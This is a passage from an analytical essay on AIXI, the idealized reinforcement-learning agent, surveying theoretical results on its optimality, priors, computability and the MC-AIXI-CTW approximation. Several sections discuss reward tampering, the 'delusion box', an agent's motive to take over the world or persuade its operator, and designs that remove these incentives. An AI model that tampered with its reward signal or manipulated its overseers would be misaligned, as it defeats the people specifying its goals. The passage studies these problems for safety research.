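Cohen and colleagues try to keep reward as the goal while limiting what the agent can gain by tampering. Their agent maximizes only the reward in its current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode, so any power it gained outside would come too late to affect that reward. They prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less, provided its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.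 The sealed room removes the agent's motive to take over the world, but the agent may still have a reason to persuade the operator to enter a higher reward.

### Replacing reward with knowledge

Most of the other proposals keep AIXI's way of learning and planning and change what it maximizes. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that knowledge isn't easy to fake, as rewards are, because an agent can't surprise itself with information that it put into the environment. He suspected that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. A knowledge-seeking agent also has no conflict between exploring and exploiting what it has learned, since exploring is its goal.

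The 2011 agent, however, sought out observations it considered improbable, a strategy that works only if the environment contains no randomness. In a random environment, Orseau said, it might spend forever staring at a television showing static, and one could fairly call that self-delusion as well.

Suppose the television shows ten pixels, each black or white at random. Every frame has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it brings 10 bits of surprise. Opening a door would show which of two equally likely theories is true. That brings 1 bit of surprise, and only once, so the 2011 agent prefers the television.

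Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the formula:

```
utility of a percept  =  uncertainty before it  −  uncertainty after it
```

Here uncertainty means the entropy of the probabilities the agent assigns to its hypotheses. If every hypothesis predicts that the television will show static, a new frame changes none of those probabilities and is worth 0 bits. Opening the door is worth 1 bit, so the agent opens it. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it couldn't escape. Aslanides and colleagues note that the knowledge-seeking agents differ from a standard Bayesian reward maximizer only in their utility functions. The delusion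 box therefore gives no reason to abandon the rest of AIXI.

According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), knowledge-seeking agents may still fail to seek knowledge if their probabilities add up to less than 1 and are not rescaled.

A more serious limitation is that few people want an agent that only learns. *Model-based Utility Functions* rejects this solution as too specialized because designers want to choose their agents' goals. A knowledge seeker has no reason to cure a disease it already understands, or to avoid a harmful experiment that would teach it a great deal.

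### Treating the reward as evidence

In their 2016 proposal, Everitt and Hutter try to keep reward as a way of telling the agent what to do. They begin with a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realize that it can alter its sensors to report a win every time. Designers could instead give the agent a utility function over states of the board, so that it would gain nothing by faking the signal. But they would then have to write such a function, which is hard for a goal such as making people happy.

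In Everitt and Hutter's scheme, a judge who knows the true utility function looks at the state of the world and sends a reward. The agent treats the reward as evidence about that function and tries to maximize the function itself. But they prove that without a further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does. Faking the evidence is just as attractive as faking the reward, because a false signal can persuade the agent that it has already succeeded.

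The restriction uses two predictions that the agent can make about any state:

- **B** is the probability that its sensor will report a given reward in that state.
- **C** is the probability that the state deserves that reward, given what the agent believes about the true utility function.

Suppose the chess agent has no idea which positions are wins. For an ordinary position, the probability of a reward of 1 is one half under both B and C. If the agent has set its sensor to always report 1, that probability rises to nearly 1 under B but stays at one half under C. The agent may choose only actions after which B and C agree, so it may not tamper with the sensor in this way.

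Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the reward signal drops out of the agent's calculation, leaving the expected utility of the state, averaged over the utility functions the agent considers possible. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it gains nothing by faking them, so the designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor works and that at least one permitted action exists. To show that the agent also learns the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that its sensors go wrong only if it deliberately interferes with them. They leave open how designers could reliably choose the agent's initial beliefs about the utility function so that B and C agree when they should.

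In a later paper, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) treat tampering as one of several ways for an agent's goals to differ from its designers' goals. They define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designers' utility. They average over what the agent's behavior brings about, so a disagreement about situations that never arise doesn't count. They find sources of misalignment whether the rewards come from a fixed program, a human, or a function that the agent learns as it goes.

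*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) replaced that report with an analysis of two kinds of tampering. An agent might change the function that calculates its reward, or give that function false inputs. In the chess example, it could rewrite the scoring program or show the program a fake board. The paper describes design principles that together can remove the agent's incentive to do either. These principles add to the theory of ideal agents, and more computing power would not have supplied them.

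### Letting the designers choose any goal

Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI furthest. Their version can maximize almost any utility function over whole histories, with or without rewards. They say Hutter originally chose reward because reinforcement learning looked promising, and that safety may require a goal users can specify separately from the rest of the agent.

They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history must nearly settle the value of the whole. To show what can go wrong without continuity, they imagine a button that gives utility only once, in the amount 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better. But an agent that always waits gets nothing, so no policy is best.

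This freedom does not by itself solve the delusion box problem. The utility function still evaluates histories of actions and percepts, and the box can rewrite the percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a continuous utility function of this kind and still uses the box. The history also records the agent's instructions to the box, so designers could assign a low value to any history that contains tampering. But they would have to recognize tampering in advance, a requirement that Everitt and Hutter's restriction was meant to avoid.

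Wyeth accepts that choosing a utility function that fits human values is roughly equivalent to solving the whole alignment problem. He says AIXI separates that problem, to some extent, from the problem of pursuing a goal well, but doesn't solve the alignment problem.

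## How strong are the proofs that AIXI is optimal?

AIXI is supposed to solve the problem of pursuing a given goal well, and the third premise of the defense is that it picks out the best behavior for an agent that really is separate from its environment. Even if nothing can damage the agent, no delusion box exists and everyone is happy with the reward, this premise holds only if AIXI is the best policy in some sense that matters. Hutter and his colleagues have studied several such senses, and they have also produced most of the negative results.

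### What "optimal" could mean

No learner can meet the obvious standard of getting the most reward possible in the actual environment, because the learner would have to know the environment from the start. A usable standard has to allow for the learner's ignorance.

As before, V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The theorems below usually discount later rewards and rescale the total so that it is 0 if the policy never gets any reward and 1 if it gets full reward in every cycle. V*(μ) is the highest value any policy reaches in μ, and w(μ) is the weight the prior gives to μ. V(π, μ, h) and V*(μ, h) count only the rewards after a history h.

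| Sense of "optimal" | What it requires of π | Does AIXI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | No policy has a higher Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ) | Yes, by definition |
| Highest Legg-Hutter intelligence | No policy has a higher Υ(π) | Yes, if Υ uses AIXI's own prior |
| Pareto optimal | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes |
| Self-optimizing | V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) goes to 0 in every μ, whatever history the agent is given | Not among all computable environments |
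| Strongly asymptotically optimal | The same gap goes to 0 in every μ on the histories that π itself produces | No |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The average of that gap over time goes to 0 in every μ | No |

AIXI's proponents now stress its Bayes-optimality, meaning that no other agent gets a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though others may get more reward in a particular environment. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls it AIXI's defining feature.

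The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent restates the claim that it is Bayes-optimal, so it adds no evidence for AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the doctoral thesis of Hutter's student Jan Leike, proves that the intelligence measure Υ equals the quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior maximizes. Bayes-optimality means little unless the prior is good, since an agent certain that the world will end tomorrow can be Bayes-optimal for that belief.

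The last three senses of optimality are harder to satisfy trivially. They ignore the weights and depend on whether the agent eventually does well in whichever environment it is in.

Self-optimization once looked like the best evidence that AIXI is optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments, the Bayesian agent for that class is too. But no policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments, because it would have to do well even after a history that somebody else chose. If nobody pressed the right-hand button in that history, the policy has no evidence of what the button does.

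The theorem does help in some easier classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A Bayes-optimal agent in this class becomes strongly asymptotically optimal, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

### Where AIXI settles for too little

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau, one of the inventors of the delusion box, disproved this in 2010.

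In the proof, the left button gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Testing the right button takes a run of cycles without reward, and each new attempt takes longer than the last. After enough failures, AIXI calculates that another attempt isn't worth the reward it would give up, and it never tries again. The world then changes so that the right button would give 1 in every cycle, but AIXI goes on collecting 1/2, and the gap never closes. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", and it applies to every Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments, whatever its prior.

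Aslanides and colleagues saw something similar in a small simulation. Their approximation of AIXI explored much of a 20-by-20-tile maze, found a mediocre source of reward and stayed there. It never reached the better source near the top.

Switching to another agent would not avoid this, because Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even if every environment is deterministic. Their proof also uses two actions. "Up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually get close to 1/2 in this environment, so after some point it can no longer choose "down" many times in a row.

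Suppose the next ten cycles carry a quarter of the agent's total weight on the future, and the policy never plays "down" ten times in a row after the date in question. Suppose also that a second world is identical up to that date, but ten "downs" in a row after it unlock a reward of 1 forever. Playing "down" from then on is worth about 3/4, because the agent loses only the first quarter. An agent following the policy sees exactly what it saw in the first world, so it never unlocks the reward and gets at most 1/2.

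An agent that looks ahead in proportion to its age cannot achieve even weak asymptotic optimality. At cycle 1,000, it might have to explore for another 1,000 cycles to find out what it is missing, and it can't keep doing that without its average performance falling short of optimal.

For agents with a steadier horizon, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy. In cycle n it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts about log n cycles. The rest of the time it picks the first environment on its list that fits the history and acts optimally for that one. By a rough calculation, it explores for about a hundred of the first million cycles. The bursts never stop, but the average loss per cycle from exploring approaches zero. AIXI as defined has no exploration of this kind, but Lattimore and Hutter expected that adding it would make AIXI weakly optimal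 too.

### What it costs to explore forever

The 2011 impossibility result covers only deterministic policies. Its proof changes the environment after the time when the policy stops exploring, and that time can't be predicted for an agent that decides at random. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) studies an agent that picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. The expected difference between this agent's performance and the best policy's goes to zero over time.

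*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) then presented an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. The proof requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing.

So AIXI lacks a property that other idealized agents have. That would be a serious defect if the property were clearly desirable, but the same three researchers soon gave a reason to doubt that it is.

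In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any event an asymptotically optimal agent could bring about either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. This is because the agent has to try everything again and again to be sure that it isn't missing something better. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, but the result holds without that assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

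An agent that enters a trap with no exit would still count as asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy *from its present position*, and every policy does equally badly inside the trap. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure good results in the short run. Aslanides and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with their approximation of AIXI in a 10-by-10 maze with one source of reward. The AIXI agent earned more on average over 50 runs, even though the guarantee applies only to Thompson sampling. Part of the reason was that both agents could plan only six steps ahead, so when the Thompson sampler guessed that the reward was further away than that, it couldn't plan a route there.

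Failing to be asymptotically optimal therefore seems a fairly mild charge against AIXI. The results about its prior are more damaging.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

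A policy that always presses the left button is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. To do better anywhere, another policy must act differently at some point. Suppose it first presses right in cycle 10. There is a computable environment that behaves as expected for nine cycles, then gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the agent pressed left in cycle 10, and 0 if it didn't. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't beat always pressing left in the Pareto sense.

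Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has enough of them to outperform each rival in at least one. They are also simple, so excluding more complicated environments would not solve the problem. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lists Pareto optimality among the standards that are too weak to be useful.

### Who is intelligent depends on the reference machine

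Legg-Hutter intelligence does separate good policies from bad ones. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments never give reward and others always do, whatever the policy. AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimizes expected reward, has the lowest score. With a suitably symmetrical prior, a policy of acting at random scores 1/2.

But the ranking depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that no one can prove, as researchers had hoped to, that the choice of machine matters as little for AIXI as it does for a pure predictor.

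Suppose AIXI's first action under its usual prior is "left". A different reference machine for the intelligence test can give 99% of the weight to a world where starting with "left" leads to no reward forever and starting with anything else leads to maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that starts with "right" scores at least 0.99, even if nothing it does afterwards is sensible.

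Even if the test stays fixed, some choices of prior make AIXI score almost as low as the reward minimizer. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

With a fixed lifetime, a prior can make AIXI indifferent between all policies. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine on which every program that rewards pressing the left button is matched by an equally short program that rewards pressing the right one, and the same holds for every longer sequence of actions. The differences cancel, so every policy counts as optimal. The machine is artificial, however. Its shortest program is longer in bits than the agent's lifetime in cycles, and the construction would fail if the agent lived longer.

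### A prior that forbids experiments

The "dogmatic prior" is harder to dismiss. Any computable policy can serve as the dogma. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates.

Suppose that obeying is worth 0.1, which is poor on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the prior give 0.95 to the punishing world and the other 0.05 to the usual mixture of all computable environments:

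| Choice | Value in the punishing world (95%) | Value in the usual mixture (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Disobey | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.05 |

AIXI obeys, even if it thinks that disobedience would bring the maximum reward in every world but the punishing one.

AIXI also never finds out that it is wrong. While it obeys, the punishing world and the usual mixture predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees can change the odds of 19 to 1 between them. Even if disobeying were actually worth 0.9, AIXI would still be getting 0.1 after a million cycles. It would consider disobeying only if it expected obedience to bring less than 0.05, because it would then have little to lose.

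This prior is fairly close to an ordinary one. Cutting the weight of every ordinary program to a twentieth has the same effect as making each program between four and five bits longer. A predictor would make at most a few more mistakes as a result, but AIXI, in this example, loses eight-ninths of the available reward.

Leike and Hutter apply this to easy tasks. If AIXI has to guess the next bit of a sequence and its dogma is right about only every third bit, it earns 1/3 per guess, less than it would by tossing a coin. The problem disappears if AIXI looks only one cycle ahead, because the threat of hell can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward.

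The anvil puzzle worried critics because AIXI might give too little weight to disaster, whereas here it gives too much. In both cases, AIXI acts on its prior because it lacks the evidence that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter write that their findings undermine all existing optimality properties for AIXI, and that no remaining optimality result is both non-trivial and non-subjective. They write that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", but it is a relative theory that depends on the choice of reference machine. They end the paper by asking what a good notion of optimality would be, a question Hutter had left open in 2009.

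### Wyeth's reply

Wyeth considers the bad-prior result natural and no real obstacle to the theory. He thinks people were wrong to treat the universal prior as perfect ignorance. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a reference machine builds some knowledge into the agent.

Wyeth also defends AIXI's reluctance to explore. He calls it reasonable, "a feature not a bug", that AIXI refuses experiments it judges too risky. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. If its other beliefs are wrong, people can correct them by giving it a suitable record of actions and percepts instead of letting it find out for itself.

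The theorems support much of this. Agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal tend to destroy themselves, so some caution is sensible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also explains that a Bayesian agent that explores too little on its own can still learn to act optimally from the history of a policy that explores enough. In the worked example, a single recorded act of disobedience followed by any reward would rule out the punishing world.

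Still, the dogmatic agent is cautious only because somebody chose an odd universal Turing machine, which makes it expect a punishment for which it has no evidence. Its caution is reasonable only if its prior is, and AIXI's equation doesn't determine which priors are reasonable. The remedy has the same limit, because somebody outside the agent has to suspect the false belief and supply the right data. Some of the good behavior that people credit to the ideal then comes from that person's judgment.

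### The search for a natural reference machine

The natural response is to rule out strange reference machines. If one machine were clearly the right choice, "AIXI" would again refer to a single agent, and Leike and Hutter's examples would matter little.

Nobody has found such a machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and to find a stable average over all of them, but no such average exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard.

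*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a code for writing down programs, and that people may find it easier to agree on a natural code. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message becomes the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. Solomonoff had found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he thought a prior should be subjective.

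The most practical proposal comes from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which suggests that researchers agree on one minimal machine as a convention and account separately for each agent's background knowledge. The choice of minimal machine then matters little, as long as it is small and can run the programs used in the proofs efficiently. This makes the knowledge in a prior explicit, as Wyeth's reply seems to require. But the proposal doesn't specify which knowledge an ideal agent should start with, and a dogma would be listed as background knowledge.

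People who try to apply the theory also run into this problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), an attempt to turn Υ into a working test, reports that no canonical machine exists and that the choice of machine can change the scores of limited agents significantly. According to the paper, AIXI should do well on any machine if agents are allowed to train on sample environments before the test, which again means supplying the missing data from outside. Genewein and colleagues also allow that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest that training on as much data from interesting sources as possible may be the remedy.

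Some doubt that environments should be weighted by simplicity at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring performance over a wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

Christiano has raised the worry that even an ordinary universal prior could be bad. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and the inhabitants might try to manipulate anyone who relies on the prior for predictions. Wyeth first thought this argument weak and now finds it plausible, though he considers it a needlessly complicated example of a bad prior that prevents exploration. If Christiano is right, excluding obviously rigged machines would not rule out every bad prior.

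### How much of the definition claim survives

The definition claim still holds in a conditional form. Given a prior over computable environments, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI's rule for choosing actions. This result is useful because it determines how to trade present reward against information.

AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior, so the third premise of the defense holds only with that qualification. Each reference machine gives a different AIXI, some of these behave stupidly by the standards of others, and no theorem establishes which one is right. The stronger reading, that AIXI is simply the best agent for an unknown world, therefore fails. A designer can use AIXI to judge whether an agent acts well on its beliefs, but not whether it started with sensible ones.

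The buddy environments, the world that changes after the agent stops looking and the threat of hell all fit Hutter's model of two machines joined by two tapes, so the problems they raise don't come from embedding. A defender therefore can't reply that these cases lie outside the setting AIXI describes. The MIRI critics conceded more than Hutter's own theorems support when they mostly accepted AIXI as the right account of an agent outside its world.

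## Does a better approximation of AIXI make a better real agent?

Even a designer who starts with a sensible prior cannot run AIXI and has to build something simpler. Hutter advises replacing each impossible part of AIXI with a feasible one, as chess programmers do with minimax. This advice depends on the approximation claim, that real agents improve as they come closer to AIXI. The main argument for it is the comparison with chess, and the best-known evidence is a program that Hutter and four colleagues built around 2009.

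### Chess and the clock

Minimax is a good guide for chess programs partly because thinking about a move doesn't change the position on the board, no matter how long the program thinks or how hot its processor gets. Programmers can therefore ask which move is best without asking how anyone would find it.

In tournament chess, a program that thinks for too long loses on the clock, but minimax has no term for time. Programmers deal with this fairly easily by giving each move a share of the time that remains. So a standard can leave out a downside of thinking and still be useful, as long as designers can handle that downside separately.

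AIXI's standard ignores how long a program takes to choose an action, but in the real world that delay can affect the reward. Suppose a machine sorts letters on a moving belt. Each letter stays within reach for five seconds, and each correct sort earns a reward of 1. Two programs have the same policy, meaning they give the same action for every history, and that policy sorts every letter correctly. One program takes a second to answer and the other takes an hour. Both get the same score under AIXI's standard, because V(π, μ) depends only on the policy π and the environment μ. On the belt, the first program earns 1 per letter, while the second earns nothing because each letter is out of reach before it answers.

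The standard misses the difference because Hutter's environment waits. Nothing new appears on the agent's tape until the agent has acted.

A defender could treat the delay as part of the environment. A world where every action takes effect an hour late is computable, so it is among the environments AIXI considers, and AIXI could learn to choose for the letter that will be there in an hour. This works when the delay is constant. But most programs take longer over hard cases than easy ones, and two programs with the same policy may be slow in different cases. They then face different environments, so a score for the policy alone cannot determine which program is better. The same problem arises with the energy a program uses and the heat it gives off, which Soares turned into one of his games against AIXItl.

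### Hutter on limited computing power

In the 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter responded to the criticism that AIXI ignores computation by saying that a notion of intelligence without computational limits is "extremely useful". He said that one with those limits would be even more useful, but that nobody had produced one that was even halfway satisfactory. He noted that physicists keep proposing theories that are harder to compute, and that computation plays no fundamental part in those theories. He also wondered whether AI researchers would care less about computing time if they worked in philosophy departments, where few people who write about induction ask how long the answer takes to compute.

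The comparison with physics doesn't quite fit. An agent's calculation is part of what a theory of agents describes, and it can change how much reward the agent gets, whereas a planet follows the same orbit however long an astronomer takes to calculate it.

Later in the interview, Hutter said that AIXI is optimal in the reward it collects over its interaction cycles, but that it needs infinite time to produce one action, and "the world continues whether you want it or not". It would be optimal in the real world if an oracle supplied each answer within the agent's reaction time, perhaps 100 milliseconds.

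This seems to concede the point about the mail sorter. AIXI's equation gives the best action for an agent whose computation uses no time or other resources, which isn't true of any approximation.

### In what sense AIXI is a limit

Only some versions of AIXI are what a learning program would become with ever more computing power, though people often describe AIXI in general this way.

In 2012, Hutter called AIXI "only limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its choice of action until it settled on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. They prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit-computable.

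A program that keeps refining its estimates may never settle on AIXI's choice, for two reasons. First, if pressing left and pressing right are worth exactly the same, the program might put left ahead after an hour, right ahead after two hours, and so on forever. Second, when the agent has no fixed lifetime, the original formula counts only the rewards in futures that never end, and identifying those futures is too hard even for a program that may revise its answer forever.

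Leike and Hutter then remove both obstacles. They accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and they add up rewards cycle by cycle, as Martin and colleagues later did in their work on death. These changes make a nearly optimal AIXI with an unlimited lifetime limit-computable. Adding up rewards this way also corrects an odd preference in the original formula. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and is followed by an endless future without rewards. The original formula chooses the second action because it ignores every future that ends.

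The negative result covers only AIXI with an unlimited lifetime and a specially chosen reference machine. For the fixed lifetime in Hutter's 2012 formula, Leike and Hutter prove only that AIXI is not computable, which leaves open whether Hutter's description was right. Researchers have since found that a version of AIXI that can model itself is limit-computable without any margin.

The proof that AIXI is not computable also shows that every deterministic approximation a computer can run fails completely in at least one environment where AIXI does not. That environment contains a copy of the agent's program. It gives no reward while the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. The agent never departs from its own program, so it never gets a reward. AIXI would eventually try something else, because the reward it expects from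 carrying on sinks toward zero while the weight it gives this environment does not shrink. Few people would worry about meeting such an environment in practice.

A more practical problem is that a program can have AIXI as its limit and still take arbitrarily long to approach it. If a program eventually settles on the nearly optimal AIXI's choice, we could alter it to answer "drop the anvil" for the first thousand years, and it would still have the same limit. Nobody would build the altered program, and a defender can say that a sensible approximation gives decent answers early on. But then those early answers are the reason to use the approximation, and having AIXI as its limit adds little.

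AIXI is not the only candidate for an ideal agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a limit-computable agent that, unlike AIXI, is weakly asymptotically optimal. A designer with more computing power could approximate either one more closely.

### What the limit leaves out

A limit can also lack properties that everything approaching it has. The philosopher of science John Norton discussed such cases in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012). As a ball of radius 1 stretches into a longer and longer ellipsoid whose middle keeps that radius, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape seems to approach an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a value about 15% too low.

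Similarly, a list of hypotheses like AIXI's can, in principle, include a world that contains a computable approximation of AIXI, but not one that contains AIXI itself.

A defender can answer that physicists treat water as a continuous fluid although it consists of molecules. This works well for the flow of a river, which doesn't depend on individual molecules. Similarly, AIXI may be a good guide to how very capable agents learn from data and plan ahead. But AIXI, as the limit, may differ from its approximations on whether an agent understands that it runs on hardware.

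Critics therefore can't infer that every close approximation of AIXI would share its blindness to its own hardware. A theorem about AIXI is also not enough for defenders to conclude that a close approximation would be safe.

### A working approximation

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical agent based on AIXI, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced AIXI's two main parts, learning and planning.

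AIXI learns by weighing every program, while MC-AIXI-CTW weighs only simple rules that predict the next bit from what has usually followed the most recent bits of the history. Each rule forms a tree because its prediction may depend on only one recent bit in some cases and thirty in others. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), which describes a simpler version of the agent, gives each tree a starting weight of 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the length of a code for the tree. Small trees therefore get more weight, as short programs do in AIXI. Context tree weighting, a data compression method, then computes the exact average over all trees up to a chosen depth without going through them one by one.

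AIXI plans by considering every possible future, while MC-AIXI-CTW samples them. In one task, MC-AIXI-CTW had to find the rewarding corner of a 4-by-4 grid. With four actions, two possible percepts and a plan of 12 cycles, the full tree has 8¹², or about 69 billion, branches. The agent simulated 500 futures before each move, trying promising actions more often.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which gives a report of the tiger's location that is correct 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of −6.5. After two matching reports, it is about 6.7. A good agent therefore has to plan to gather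 information before it opens a door.

The agent reached optimal or nearly optimal scores on eight of the nine problems. These are the resources it needed for five of them:

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
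| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the agent could see only part of the maze. The best possible score is unknown. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. Hutter wrote in 2012 that such results had finally muted the criticism that his approach was only a theory.

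This is evidence for the approximation claim, though only on a small scale. The agent came from AIXI's equation, and it worked. On problems that needed a lot of planning, such as the tiger problem, it had to imagine many more futures to do well, so a closer approximation to AIXI's full search improved its performance there.

However, the results depended partly on Veness and colleagues, who chose how far back and ahead the agent looked for each problem separately. It looked ahead as little as 2 cycles in poker and as many as 12 in the grid. Hutter said in the 2020 interview that the approximation succeeded on "small toy problems" and that generality has drawbacks.

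The tests also kept two features of Hutter's model that the critics question. First, the environment waited for the agent, so the tiger stayed behind its door during the 10.6 seconds of search. Second, none of the nine problems let the agent damage itself; it could only lose points. When a ghost caught Pacman, the agent lost 50 points and the game restarted, while the program choosing the moves kept running on a computer outside the maze. The tests therefore didn't address the anvil puzzle, and we can't use these scores to predict whether a better approximation would be more or less likely to destroy its own computer.

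### When a partial copy does worse

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting all the others is, in general, no longer the best policy. An economy that meets more of the conditions may be worse than one that meets fewer.

MC-AIXI-CTW is an example of an agent with the same problem. AIXI never explores at random, and it plans to the end of its life. MC-AIXI-CTW can't plan that far ahead, so it would miss experiments whose benefits come later. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take some actions at random while it was learning. At the start of training, between 90% and 99.99% of its actions were random, depending on the task, and the share fell over time. They turned off this random exploration when they measured its scores.

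The two-button agent shows why this can help. It is sure that the left button gives 1, and it sees a 20% chance that the right button always gives 4 and an 80% chance that it always gives 0. Suppose the agent will live for 100 cycles but can plan only one cycle ahead. It presses left every time and gets 100. If its designers force it to press right once at the start, it gets 99 if the right button gives nothing and 400 if it gives 4, for an expected total of 159.2. Breaking AIXI's rule once helps this agent because it can't follow the rest of the rule, which requires planning over all 100 cycles.

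Hutter mentioned in the interview that a short program can print a sequence that looks random and whose pattern no fast algorithm can detect. For another example, suppose an agent can bet on each bit of such a sequence, winning 1 if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong. AIXI would find the program and, from then on, bet and win in almost every round. A fast agent that copied AIXI by always betting would be right half the time and lose an average of 0.5 per round, so it would do better not to bet.

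The defender can answer the second example well by saying that designers should copy AIXI's rule rather than its actions. The rule is to maximize expected reward given one's beliefs, and the fast agent believes each bit is a coin toss, so following the rule means passing. But this doesn't answer the first example, in which the agent applies the rule correctly as far as it can see and still does worse than an agent that sometimes breaks it.

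The defender can correctly add that planning further ahead would solve the problem. This suggests that the approximation claim may hold for agents already close to AIXI in every respect. A designer who can build only some of AIXI's features has to test whether each one helps without the others. Lipsey and Lancaster's result doesn't imply that most of these features will do harm.

### What researchers have built since

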